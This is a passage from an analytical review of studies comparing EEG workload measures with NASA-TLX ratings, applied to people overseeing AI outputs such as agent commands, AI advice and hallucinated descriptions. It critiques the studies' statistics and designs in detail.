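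Other physiological measures also agree only weakly with self-reports. In *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep* (2026), NASA-TLX scores correlated at only 0.13 with the rise in skin conductance during a task. *A Multimodal Approach to Measuring Listening Effort* (2024), a systematic review, found ten studies that had correlated self-reports with physiological measures. Only four reported significant correlations, and those were weak to moderate.

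### Charts, a dashboard and a prompt-writing system

In *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people to answer questions about charts. The easy questions only required finding or comparing values, while the hard ones required calculation. People gave the easy questions lower NASA-TLX scores than the medium and hard ones. Workload estimates from an EEG model did not differ significantly between any of the difficulty levels, either in this experiment or in another where eight people took a standard test of chart reading.

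The disagreement could mean that EEG and ratings measure different things, or that the EEG model didn't work on charts. Yim and colleagues trained a separate model for each person on theta signals from an easy and a hard memory task, the 1-back and the 3-back, then applied it to the chart questions. The models classified each person's memory-task recordings with 99.4% accuracy, but they may have relied partly on differences between the recordings other than workload, such as how well the electrodes touched the scalp.

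When the researchers trained a model on 18 people and tested it on the remaining one, average accuracy was 50.6%, about what guessing would achieve. Individual results ranged from 0% to 99.9%. To score 0%, the model must have separated that person's low- and high-workload recordings but labelled them the wrong way round, so the signal it detected didn't change in the same direction for everyone.

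*Evaluating Real-Time Adaptive Interfaces through EEG-derived and Self-reported Mental Workload Indicators* (Duraisamy, Attygalle and colleagues, 2026) compared ten people using an ordinary dashboard with ten others using an "adaptive" one. The adaptive dashboard changed features such as colours and line thickness as people worked, but at random, not in response to the user. The average weighted TLX score was lower for the adaptive dashboard (56.8) than for the ordinary one (64.6, p = 0.008). Theta as a share of theta plus alpha was higher for the adaptive dashboard (0.80) than for the ordinary one (0.70), which suggests more workload, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.16).

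Neither the TLX difference nor the EEG difference is secure. The degrees of freedom reported for the TLX test, 35.74, fit 19 ratings per group, but each group had ten people. If the reported standard deviations describe variation between people, a test with ten people per group gives a p-value of about 0.055. The EEG difference may have existed before anyone used the dashboard. Another EEG score, which compares the theta share during a task with its level in the 15 seconds beforehand, was lower for the adaptive dashboard, in agreement with the ratings. This suggests the adaptive group's theta share was already higher at baseline.

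Duraisamy and colleagues interpret the higher theta share as engagement, so they see no contradiction with the lower ratings. If the share had fallen, they could have reported that both measures showed less workload. Theta share can't test whether EEG and the ratings agree if it is interpreted as workload or engagement depending on which fits the ratings.

The third comparison is the closest to ordinary work with AI. In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) had four people write prompts asking a chatbot to do a complex task, such as planning a curriculum. They did this unaided on one day, then again on another day with a system that questioned them and wrote the prompt. The average Raw TLX score fell from 39.6 to 21.7, with a drop for all four people. The average theta/alpha ratio fell from 3.39 to 2.91, with a drop for three of the four.

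The average EEG ratio and the average TLX score therefore moved in the same direction. But across the eight pairs of readings, two from each person, the rank correlation was −0.08. The changes in the two measures had a correlation of −0.82 (p = 0.18), meaning that people whose ratio fell more tended to have smaller falls in TLX. With four people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from almost −1 to about 0.67, so it rules out very little. Sankar and colleagues stress that their results are exploratory. Everyone also used the system second, and repeating a task would probably make it easier even without the system.

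Some studies do find agreement. Yim and colleagues cite one on forklift training in virtual reality, in which theta correlated with ratings of mental demand, performance and frustration. But the electrodes and frequency bands that correlate with NASA-TLX vary from study to study, as one would also expect if researchers tested many combinations and some were significant by chance.

### What a perfect correlation is worth with four people

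A pilot by Yim and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. Four men each did four ten-minute tasks, two on memory for locations and two on arithmetic, and completed NASA-TLX after each task. For each task, the researchers correlated the men's scores with their theta power in 34 signals, from 32 electrodes and two averages of electrodes. They found four perfect rank correlations, in which the men ranked in the same order by theta power as by workload score, and reported each as p < 0.001.

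That p-value is impossible with four people. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to put four people in order. If theta has nothing to do with the ratings, each order is equally likely. One of them matches the ratings exactly and one is the exact reverse:

- Exact two-sided p-value = 2 / 24 ≈ 0.08
- Number of correlations = 34 signals × 4 tasks = 136
- Perfect positive correlations expected by chance = 136 / 24 ≈ 5.7

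The reported p-value probably comes from a standard approximation that gives zero for any perfect correlation, however small the sample. The pilot found four perfect correlations, fewer than the five or six that chance alone would produce.

That expected number assumes that no two of the men gave the same workload score in a task. A tie would make a perfect correlation impossible in that task and lower the expected number. The actual number could also differ a lot from the expected one, because nearby electrodes record much the same signal, so perfect correlations tend to come in groups. Three of the four perfect correlations were in the same task. They came from two electrodes just above the eyes and an average that included one of them. Eye movements easily contaminate theta there.

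Yim and colleagues mainly conclude the opposite, that the shortage of significant correlations points to a discrepancy between EEG and ratings. The pilot can't support that either. With only four participants, even perfect agreement between the two measures would not have been significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could not have detected agreement in any single comparison.

### Why the two might disagree

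EEG and NASA-TLX may disagree because they measure different things. The questionnaire includes items that have no obvious connection to theta. In the prompt-writing study, physical demand was, oddly, the highest of the unaided ratings. It fell by 22.5 points, which alone lowered the total by almost 4 points. Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing theta with the mental demand rating instead of the total.

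Perceived effort may also differ from actual effort. Matthews and colleagues cite a driving simulator study in which people reported less effort when the lanes were wider, although they drove considerably faster. This fits the researchers' view that better instruments alone wouldn't bring the measures into agreement.

Another difference is that an EEG reading covers seconds, while a rating covers a whole task as the person remembers it. If the developer's theta jumps during five alarming prompts and is low during the other fifty-five, her average theta may barely change, but those five prompts may dominate her rating. More frequent ratings would make the comparison fairer.

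Random error weakens correlations as well. Reliability can be expressed as the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. The usual formula for its effect is:

- Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √0.4 ≈ 0.38. A researcher might then conclude that the measures have little in common, even though they are fairly strongly related.

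This doesn't seem to explain the 150-person study, whose individual measures were reliable. But the difference between two reliable readings can still be unreliable. Theta is reliable partly because a person's skull and habitual brain rhythms stay the same between sessions, and their effects cancel out when a researcher subtracts one of that person's readings from another. Suppose readings in an easy and a hard session each have a reliability of 0.9, vary equally between people, and correlate at 0.8. The reliability of the difference is then only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Analyses of changes, like the one that produced the "effort" factor, can therefore contain a lot of random error even when the original readings don't.

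The correlation between EEG and NASA-TLX also depends on how much demand varies across sessions. If every session is about equally hard, most of the variation in both measures is error, which weakens the correlation. A very wide range of demand strengthens it. *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between NASA-TLX and heart rate variability, whereas other studies often find 0.10 to 0.30. The paper attributes the difference mainly to its design, which pooled 90 observations from three very different levels of crowding. In such a design, any two measures that change with crowding will correlate with each other.

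The last explanation is that researchers often compare people with one another when they want to know what happens within a person. Here are three imaginary developers who each do an easy and a hard session:

| Developer | Theta, easy | Theta, hard | TLX, easy | TLX, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 12 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 40 | 55 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 60 | 75 |

For every developer, theta and TLX scores both rise from one session to the other, so both measures indicate that the same session was harder. But within each session, the developer with the most theta has the lowest TLX score, and the correlation across developers is −1. Pooling all six pairs of readings, as the prompt-writing study did with its eight, gives a correlation of −0.68. None of these correlations reveals that both measures rose for every developer.

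Something similar may have happened in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Thirty people watched objects moving on a screen, remembered their positions and predicted where they would go. Those who reported more workload tended to have less frontal theta, with correlations between −0.37 and −0.52 at different stages of the task. But the researchers did not vary the workload, so the result can't show how one person's theta changes when the work gets harder. They also used absolute power, which depends partly on the skull. They calculated these correlations only for EEG measures that had already differed between high and low raters in the same data, which probably makes the correlations look stronger than they are.

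*A Multilevel Approach to Relating Subjective Workload to Performance* points out that workload studies often fail to separate differences between people from changes within each person. To study the changes, researchers can record each person in many sessions, subtract that person's average from each measure, and correlate what remains. Matthews and colleagues think the measures may agree better when compared this way, but add that better agreement wouldn't establish a single quantity called workload that applies across people and tasks.

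The three newer studies are so small, or depend so much on one model, that error could explain most of their disagreements. The 150-person study is much harder to dismiss, and it gives good reason not to expect EEG and NASA-TLX to rank people in the same order. It is less clear from that study whether one developer's theta power and NASA-TLX ratings would rise and fall together over a month of sessions.

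### Does a mismatch reveal unconscious effort?

Yim and colleagues picked out cases in which people reported low workload but the EEG model estimated high workload. Frontal theta was raised in these cases, and the researchers conclude that people were making an effort they weren't aware of.

The argument is circular. The model estimates workload from theta signals, so the cases it classifies as "high" will tend to have whatever theta pattern it learned to associate with the harder memory task. Finding that pattern in them doesn't show that anyone was making an effort. Yim and colleagues also found lower alpha in these cases, which is slightly better evidence because alpha wasn't an input to the model. However, they acknowledge that alpha also responds to fatigue and disengagement.

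Random error would produce such cases even if EEG and NASA-TLX measured exactly the same thing. With the reliabilities from the earlier example, 0.8 and 0.5, their correlation would be √0.4 ≈ 0.63. If a researcher split both measures at the median, about 28% of cases would be high on one and low on the other, assuming the readings follow bell curves. Half of those, or 14% of all cases, would combine a low rating with a high EEG reading and look like unconscious effort. The other half would combine a high rating with a low EEG reading. Yim and colleagues also found cases of this second kind and accept that unconscious effort can't explain them, whereas random error can explain both kinds.

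Stronger evidence for unconscious effort would have to come from a measure other than EEG or NASA-TLX. For example, the developer could press a button whenever she hears a tone. Slow responses would suggest that the prompts leave her little spare capacity. If she responds more slowly in sessions with high theta and low ratings than in sessions where both are low, something is probably using that capacity. The test isn't perfect, since she may choose to neglect the tones.

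The researchers would also have to choose the theta cut-off using other data, rule out tiredness and differences in eye movements, and show that the mismatch recurs when she repeats the same work. Even then, the effort might not be unconscious. She may have noticed it but forgotten it before filling in the form, or thought it too ordinary to report. Asking her immediately after each short stretch of work would help rule out forgetting. Yim and colleagues collected ratings after every chart question, but they report no independent sign of effort in the mismatched cases.

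### Using one measure as the truth for the other

If the developer's theta is high and her rating is low, a researcher cannot tell from those two numbers alone which one is wrong. Her theta may be high because she is tired, and her rating may be low because she has a low standard for checking commands. Yet researchers often treat one measure as correct when they evaluate the other, most clearly when they train an EEG classifier on NASA-TLX scores.

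Such a classifier learns to predict questionnaire answers, so high accuracy is useful if an employer wants those answers, for instance as a live estimate that avoids interrupting people with questions. High accuracy doesn't show that the classifier measures workload more objectively than the questionnaire does, and the classifier's output can't independently confirm the ratings. Yim and colleagues criticise the use of TLX labels for this reason, citing an earlier model of their own. They instead took the labels from the memory tasks, which avoids relying on people's ratings but assumes that the 3-back loads everybody more than the 1-back.

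TLX labels are also coarse. If the developer's score for the hour is 50, each of the 1,800 two-second windows in that hour gets the label 50, including the ones in which she was waiting for the next prompt. Random errors in the labels do less harm, because a model trained on enough data can average them out and might in principle become more accurate than its labels. But it can't average out consistent errors, so if people who stop reading the prompts report low workload, the model will learn to treat whatever their EEGs have in common as a sign of low workload.

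The six separate ratings don't solve this. Wong and colleagues trained models to predict each rating and found that much the same groups of electrodes, mostly frontal, were important for all six. They suggest that the six dimensions reflect overlapping brain processes. But the ratings often rise and fall together, and the models may partly have learned to recognise which task a recording came from. These results give no reason to think that EEG could show whether a high score comes from time pressure or from frustration.

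To judge between the two measures, a researcher needs a separate outcome, such as how many planted errors people catch. The vehicle study is a partial example. Its workload and stress questionnaires and its physiological measures together explained about 40% of the variation between people in how well they noticed changes on the map. The questionnaires added 20 percentage points to what the physiological measures explained alone, and the physiological measures added 8 points to what the questionnaires explained alone. Neither could have added anything if the two had agreed perfectly.

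The 40% figure would probably be lower in a new group, because the analysis used only physiological measures that had already correlated with performance in the same people. The EEG contribution came from beta, the band most susceptible to interference from muscle tension, not from theta. None of the physiological measures was related to how well people spotted threats in the video.

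## Can EEG show how hard it is to judge a single AI output?

A workload reading for the whole hour doesn't show which of the developer's sixty prompts were hard to judge. Her employer might want to know, because the hard ones could go to a second reviewer or come with a clearer explanation. But she may spend only a few seconds on each prompt, and most of the experiments so far averaged the EEG over minutes. To work with such short stretches, some researchers have tried computing band power for each decision, and others have tried looking for the brain's brief response to a particular event, such as a wrong word appearing.

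### Noisy images and an AI adviser

*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing band power on single decisions. Its 45 participants named the objects in noisy images, with advice from an image-recognition model. The study kept 34 of them, excluding those with more than ten incomplete responses.

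Each image appeared for six seconds with four possible answers, and the participant chose one. After the participant answered a question about confidence, the same image appeared for another six seconds with the AI's answer marked, and the participant made a final choice. The AI was right 80% of the time. In one of the two sessions, a heatmap also showed which parts of the image had most influenced the AI. The researchers had labelled 80 images as easy, 80 as medium and 80 as hard, based on the amount of noise and online workers' earlier results on the same images.

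Zhang and colleagues computed the theta/alpha ratio for each first decision. They then used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar readings without using labels, to divide each person's decisions into low-workload and high-workload clusters. For the images labelled easy or hard, the cluster matched the label 79% of the time.

Their measure of overreliance covers images on which the AI was wrong:

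- Relative self-reliance = correct rejections / (correct rejections + acceptances of wrong advice)

A correct rejection means keeping a first answer that was right. The odds of a correct rejection were about a tenth as high in the high-workload cluster as in the low-workload cluster (odds ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). If the statistical model coded the two clusters symmetrically, as its labels suggest, a typical participant's probability of a correct rejection was about 97% in the low-workload cluster and 74% in the high-workload cluster.

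People in the high-workload cluster were no better at accepting *correct* advice, so they weren't simply deferring to the AI. Zhang and colleagues think they became more willing to switch but worse at judging when to switch. With AI advice, people in the low-workload cluster were more accurate than either people alone or the AI alone, while those in the high-workload cluster were less accurate than the AI alone.

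The heatmaps made no significant difference. For correct rejections, the odds ratio was 1.03, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.74, so a moderate benefit or harm is possible. Zhang and colleagues point out that such heatmaps are poor at exposing mistakes, because the highlighted area often looks sensible even when the AI's answer is wrong.

Part of the fall in correct rejections comes from the scoring. If someone's first answer is wrong and the AI suggests a different wrong answer, switching counts as overreliance, but keeping the first answer doesn't count at all. Hard images produce more wrong first answers, so the score falls even if people are no more inclined to switch. Suppose they accept wrong advice 20% of the time, whatever the image:

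| Images with wrong advice | First answer right | First answer wrong | Correct rejections | Acceptances | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 easy ones | 18 | 2 | 14.4 | 4 | 78% |
| 20 hard ones | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 67% |

The odds ratio between these scores is 0.56, far from 0.10. People probably accepted more wrong advice when the EEG ratio was high.

### What the ratio measured

Zhang and colleagues used the EEG readings from the first decision, before the AI had given any advice. They also recorded the second decision, but considered the first a more faithful measure of the workload caused by the task itself. The ratio therefore reflects how hard it was to recognise the object, not how hard it was to judge the AI's answer. With a picture of a boat, the two difficulties may be almost the same, since anyone who can see the boat knows that "airplane" is wrong. With software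 they can be very different. The developer might struggle to write a command herself but easily see that the agent's version is safe, or she might know how to write it and still miss a mistake in the agent's version.

Even if the ratio rose or fell with how hard an image was to recognise, there are other possible explanations. Harder images tended to be noisier, which changes the visual information people process. Noise may also make people move their eyes more as they search the picture, and eye movements raise apparent theta at the front of the head. Participants were told to look at the centre of the screen, but the researchers relied on subtracting the average of the other electrodes from each one to remove eye signals. This can't remove most of a blink or eye movement, because the voltage is much larger near the eyes than elsewhere.

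Another possible cause is the fixed six seconds. Someone who recognises a boat immediately has nothing left to decide for several seconds, while someone looking at a hard image may need all six. The ratio could partly reflect how long the decision took, which a computer can record without an EEG cap.

The description of the analysis is also inconsistent. Three-second windows that overlap by 2.9 seconds fit into a six-second trial 31 times, but Zhang and colleagues report 58 windows. Windows of 0.3 seconds that overlap by 0.2 seconds would fit 58 times. If they used windows that short, they could only separate frequencies about 3.3 cycles per second apart, which is too coarse to distinguish theta from alpha properly.

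### Would an easier measure have done as well?

Zhang and colleagues argue for EEG partly because asking people how hard a decision was may distract them from making it. After each first decision, they asked participants how confident they were, but they didn't analyse the answers. They also left the preset difficulty labels out of their models of reliance, so they didn't test whether EEG predicted overreliance better than stated confidence or the difficulty labels did.

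There is some indirect evidence that EEG added information to the difficulty labels. Suppose only the labels mattered, and people accepted 5% of wrong advice on easy images and 35% on hard ones, which gives an odds ratio of 0.10 for rejecting it. EEG clusters that matched the labels 79% of the time would mix the two kinds of image:

- Wrong advice accepted in the low-workload cluster = 0.79 × 5% + 0.21 × 35% ≈ 11%
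- Wrong advice accepted in the high-workload cluster = 0.79 × 35% + 0.21 × 5% ≈ 29%

The odds ratio between the clusters would then be only 0.32. It would reach 0.10 only if people accepted about nine in ten pieces of wrong advice on hard images and none on easy ones, and they clearly accepted less than that. So the clusters probably reflect something that the labels don't capture, such as an "easy" image that a particular person couldn't make out. This argument is rough because it ignores the medium images, and an odds ratio near the upper end of the confidence interval would be easier to explain.

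A confidence rating might measure the same thing. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two faces matched, saw AI advice, and rated their confidence in their final decision. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted it. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites a study in which more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. Confidence isn't a reliable guide either, because people can be confident and wrong, but asking for a rating is quick and requires no electrodes.

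Zhang and colleagues' method would also be hard to use for most AI oversight. They fixed the time for each decision, had to ask people to move as little as possible, and couldn't use text-based tasks. The developer reads and scrolls through text at her own pace. She also sees the agent's proposal before forming her own opinion. Zhang and colleagues note that making people decide first is known to reduce overreliance, so she may be more likely than their participants to accept wrong advice.

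### Air traffic controllers and a heatmap

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, recorded EEG from eleven expert controllers and ten students at a French aviation school as they worked with an AI's proposals in a realistic control-room simulator. The AI proposed how to keep aircraft apart, and the controllers saw its solution in two forms. The "black box" display showed the new routes and the orders to give. The heatmap display also showed which other route changes would be safe (green) or dangerous (red).

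Each person practised once with each display and then did one scenario for the analysis, with the order of the displays varied. The workload measure was again a theta/alpha ratio, but this time with a dedicated method to correct for blinks.

The ratio was lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034), by about the same amount for experts and students. Leaving out stable differences between people, the heatmap accounts for 0.22 of the variation in the ratio (partial eta squared), compared with 0.41 for theta in the cockpit simulator. Cartocci and colleagues report partial eta squared as 0.016, but their figures show that this is the share of all the variation, most of which comes from those stable differences. A value of 0.22 corresponds to an average fall of about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, so roughly seven people in ten would have a lower ratio with the heatmap.

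The added colours can't easily explain this result, because more visual information usually lowers alpha, which would raise the ratio. The heatmap may have made the proposal easier to understand, or it may have made people more willing to accept it without working through it. The researchers can't tell which happened because they recorded neither speed nor accuracy, so their suggestion that such displays could lead to fewer errors is speculation.

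Participants' opinions don't settle the question. They were slightly more willing to use the heatmap (p = 0.048), but it made no significant difference to how much they expected the tool to help their work. In interviews, experts preferred the black box and warned that the heatmap could clutter the screen and hide critical information. They may have been thinking of a busy shift rather than the scenario they had just finished. The researchers didn't use NASA-TLX or another workload questionnaire, so we don't know whether the controllers felt less loaded during the scenario.

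### Averaging the response to an event

To see how someone reacts to one wrong word in a sentence, researchers usually use event-related potentials, because band power doesn't show that reaction. They cut out the stretch of EEG that follows each event, line the stretches up at the moment the event began, and average them point by point. Voltages unrelated to the event are positive on some occasions and negative on others, so they mostly cancel, leaving any response that comes at the same delay each time.

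Computing spectral power involves squaring the signal, which removes the plus or minus sign. If a theta wave is at +5 microvolts 400 milliseconds after one word and at −5 microvolts 400 milliseconds after the next, the two average to zero in the event-related potential but add the same amount to theta power. Band power can therefore show a lasting change with no fixed timing, such as a rise in theta throughout a difficult task. An event-related potential can show what happened within a fraction of a second, but only if the researcher knows exactly when the event happened.

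In names such as N400 and P600, the letter shows whether the voltage is negative or positive, and the number is its approximate delay in milliseconds. *A time and place for language comprehension* explains that the N400 is larger for "socks" than for "butter" at the end of "He spread his warm bread with". Researchers often link the P600 to reconsidering a sentence.

### Hallucinations that people catch and miss

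*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used event-related potentials to study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by an AI. The 27 participants looked at a photograph for six seconds, read an AI-written description of it one word at a time, at 750 milliseconds per word, and then said whether the two matched. They judged 120 sentences each, half of which contained a hallucination, and were right 84% of the time.

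When people recognised a hallucination, the false word produced larger EEG responses than ordinary words did, from the earliest, at about 100 milliseconds, through the P200, N400 and P600. When they missed it, the response didn't differ significantly from the response to an ordinary word at any delay or in any region of the head.

If that is right, EEG is of little use for catching missed errors. The developer's brain would respond distinctively to a dangerous command only when she recognised the danger, and then she would presumably reject the command anyway. EEG would show no such response to the dangerous commands she approves without noticing anything wrong, which are the ones that worry her employer. The size of the response also wouldn't show how hard the error was to find, since an obvious mistake might produce a larger response than a subtle one.

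The evidence that missed errors produce no response is weak, however, because people missed so few of them. The reported accuracy implies about seven missed hallucinations per person and 53 recognised ones. The random part of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions. If the unrelated voltage typically varies by 10 microvolts:

- Random error with 53 words = 10 / √53 ≈ 1.4 microvolts
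- Random error with 7 words = 10 / √7 ≈ 3.8 microvolts

Combining 27 people reduces the noise in both averages, but the average for missed errors stays almost three times as noisy as the other. Zhu and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, and conclude that no medium-to-large effect exists. But even by their calculation, they had a 20% chance of missing an effect of that size. An ordinary two-sided test with 27 people needs an effect of about 0.56 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and correcting for testing several regions would raise that figure.

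They also suggest that people may have registered the missed errors subconsciously, because the N400 to missed errors didn't differ significantly from the N400 to recognised ones. It didn't differ significantly from the N400 to ordinary words either, so it is too uncertain to show which it resembles.

Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the kinds of word and sentence apart. The table gives the range of results for three types of model, tested on people whose data was not used in training. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is the result expected from guessing.

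| Comparison | Single words | Whole sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised errors and correct text | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Missed errors and correct text | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Recognised errors and missed errors | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.47 to 0.50 |

The models' failure with missed errors doesn't show that the brain treats a missed error like correct text, although the second row seems to suggest it. If the brain did treat them alike, the models should have separated recognised errors from missed ones about as well as they separated recognised errors from correct text, and the last row shows that they couldn't. The most likely reason is that the models had too few missed errors to learn from.

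A better test would include many more errors that people miss about half the time, so that both averages contain similar numbers of words. It could also drop the word-by-word display, which prevents rereading. In *Co‐Registered Eye‐Movements and Brain Potentials Reveal Multiple Effects of Context*, people read naturally while an eye tracker recorded when they looked at each word, and the researchers aligned the EEG to those moments. The same method could work for someone reading a permission prompt.

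### Surprise and disagreement

Even when people notice an AI's error, their brain's response to it depends on what they expected. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026), 24 people watched a simulated algorithm identify letters. They saw the correct letter first, so mistakes were easy to see. One late brain response was clearly larger for mistakes than for correct answers when the algorithm was right 90% of the time, but not significantly so when it was right 60% of the time. The mistakes were equally easy to judge in both cases, so the difference can't reflect difficulty and probably reflects surprise.

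A similar response can appear when there is no error. Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025), in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, asked 34 people what a self-driving car should do in accidents where someone had to die, then showed them an AI's supposed decision. Two late EEG responses were larger when the AI disagreed with the participant, although these dilemmas have no agreed right answer. *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* reports a similar response when an AI's feedback didn't match, but the mismatches made up only 25% of trials, and rare events tend to produce this response anyway.

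A disagreement signal might still be useful in oversight. If the developer disagrees with the agent but approves its command because she is in a hurry, her EEG might show the disagreement. To detect it, researchers would have to identify the signal after a single command, whereas these three studies compared averages over many trials.

### Counting the errors directly

Radiologists who read scans with AI help would be good subjects for this research, but there doesn't seem to be an EEG study of them judging AI advice. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) used eye tracking instead. With AI support, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas.

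*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study that tested radiologists on 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists working without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. Because the researchers knew which AI results were wrong, they could measure the effect of bad advice without EEG.

EEG would be worth adding to such a study if it could help predict which of those 14 cancers a particular radiologist was about to miss. Researchers would have to record EEG while she examined the AI's result, log her reading time, and ask how confident she was. They could then test whether adding EEG to the two simpler measures improved predictions for radiologists whose data were not used to train the prediction model.

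## When AI does part of the work, what does a low workload reading mean?

Suppose the developer's employer adds a tool that summarises each command in plain English before she approves it. A week later, her theta/alpha ratio and her NASA-TLX score have both dropped. The summaries may let her check the commands as well as before with less effort. Or she may have stopped looking at the commands and started approving them based on the summaries alone. She can perhaps oversee a second agent if checking has become easier, but if she has stopped checking, a second agent would make things worse, and she needs a reason to look at the commands again.

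It doesn't help that the two measures agree, because both can fall when someone stops checking.

### Programming with and without ChatGPT

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) compared the same people programming with and without an AI assistant. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, though they later changed the statistical model and some of the measures. Sixty computer science students, 34 in Bari and 26 in Copenhagen, did two Java tasks, with 20 minutes for each. They had ChatGPT in a pane beside the code for one task and an ordinary web page for the other. The instructions were mostly diagrams, so that students couldn't simply paste them into the chat.

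The paper's tables use different counts. Each person did two tasks, so there were 120 sessions and 120 questionnaires. Only the Bari students wore the wristband that recorded skin conductance and heart rate, so those results cover 34 people. One passage gives 30 high and 30 low performance scores, which would cover only half of the sessions.

| Measure | People | With AI, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
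| Theta/alpha ratio | 60 | Lower in the first task (β = −1.16, corrected p = 0.04), no clear difference in the second (0.15) |
| Beta power | 60 | No significant difference |
| Blink rate | 60 | No clear difference in the first task (0.09), higher in the second (1.76, corrected p < 0.01) |
| Number and length of fixations | 60 | No significant difference |
| Skin conductance (three measures) | 34 | No significant difference |
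| Heart rate variability (two measures) | 34 | No significant difference |

β is the estimated difference between the conditions, and the correction accounts for running several tests. People tend to blink less when they read something demanding, so Burelli and colleagues take both significant results as signs of lower workload with AI. They added blink rate after registering the study, so that result is more tentative.

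### Was the ratio lower overall?

The main analysis, which covers both tasks, gives a coefficient of −1.11 for AI (corrected p = 0.01). It is easy to read this as the average effect of AI over the two tasks, but it isn't. The model also let the effect of AI differ between tasks and took the first task as its reference, so −1.11 is the effect in the first task. For the second task, the interaction of 1.27 has to be added, which gives 0.16. The model's estimates for all four situations, relative to a first task without AI, are:

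| | First task | Second task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 0 | −1.03 |
| With AI | −1.11 | −0.87 |

The ratio for the first task without AI stands out, and the other three are similar. Perhaps people who had just arrived and had no help found the work especially demanding, and had settled in by the second task. The group that began without AI may also have had higher ratios to begin with, because each person did the first task either with or without AI, so the first column compares about 30 people with about 30 others.

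The average effect over both tasks is about −0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 0.2 (calculated from the reported standard errors), so the study doesn't establish that AI lowered the ratio overall. The difference between the two tasks wasn't significant (p = 0.11), so it also doesn't establish that the effect disappeared in the second task.

The analysis may also have had fewer independent readings than its model assumed. Burelli and colleagues cut the recordings into one-minute windows that overlapped by 80%, so a new window began every 12 seconds and a 20-minute task produced 96 of them. Their model included an intercept for each participant, which accounts for that person's general level, but none for each session. If a headset sat badly during one task, the model would treat the 96 distorted windows as independent evidence, and the result would look too certain.

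This matters only moderately. In the analysis of the first task alone, each person contributes a single session, so the participant intercept also accounts for effects specific to that session. The standard error there is 0.49 instead of 0.40, and the corrected p-value is 0.04 instead of 0.01. The larger p-value is the better one to use, but it corrects for only two EEG measures. Correcting for all ten signals would raise it to about 0.2, although the ratio was the researchers' primary EEG index, so there is more reason to test it separately than the other signals.

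Even if the difference is real, it is small compared with the ratio's other variation. AI, task order and their interaction together explained about 2% of the variation between windows, and stable differences between people explained about another 22%.

Burelli and colleagues conclude that experience made no difference to the effect of AI. In the first task, however, their model's estimated drop was 2.30 for undergraduates and only about 0.15 for graduate students. They tested whether the two groups differed within each condition, but not whether the drops differed. A rough calculation for that comparison gives p ≈ 0.03 before correction. With about 14 undergraduates in each condition and so many tests, the difference could well be due to chance, but it is not evidence that experience is irrelevant.

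### Performance and ratings

Two raters scored the programs for correctness. No program ran successfully against the prepared tests, with or without AI, and everyone used the full 20 minutes. The scores therefore compare unfinished work, and a lower ratio with AI can't be explained by ChatGPT finishing the task and leaving people with nothing to do.

The paper reports no comparison of NASA-TLX scores with and without AI, so we don't know whether the students felt less workload with it. The average of the six ratings had no significant relationship with performance. People who reported more effort were less likely to score well, with or without AI. Those who reported high physical demand also tended to score badly, but only without AI, which is hard to interpret for a task done at a keyboard. High ratings on the Performance scale went with better code. Burelli and colleagues infer that people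 could still judge their own work when they used AI. This follows if a high rating meant success, but on NASA's standard form a high rating means failure.

Only one result bears on whether a low theta/alpha ratio was a bad sign. People with a higher ratio early in the task tended to write better code, but the association was not significant with or without AI. Each extra unit multiplied the odds of a high score by 1.63 (interval 1.00 to 2.66) with AI and by 1.45 (0.94 to 2.23) without it. If people with low ratios had left too much to ChatGPT, we would expect a clearly stronger association with AI, but the two figures hardly differ.

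### What else could lower the ratio?

Burelli and colleagues describe the lower ratio as reduced engagement caused by handing part of the work to the model. They suggest that AI assistants prompt people to review generated code critically. That may be good advice, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone reviewed the code or accepted a mistake in it. "Reduced engagement" suggests that people were neglecting something, but the same readings would also fit people who worked just as carefully on an easier job.

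They would also fit people who spent part of the session waiting. The comparison covers whole sessions of writing prompts, waiting for answers, typing and reading. Suppose the developer's ratio is 3 whenever she checks code and 1 whenever she waits:

- Without AI, working the whole time = 3
- With AI, waiting a quarter of the time = 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5

Her session average falls even though she checks code as hard as before. Less typing could also lower the ratio, because hand movement reduces alpha power.

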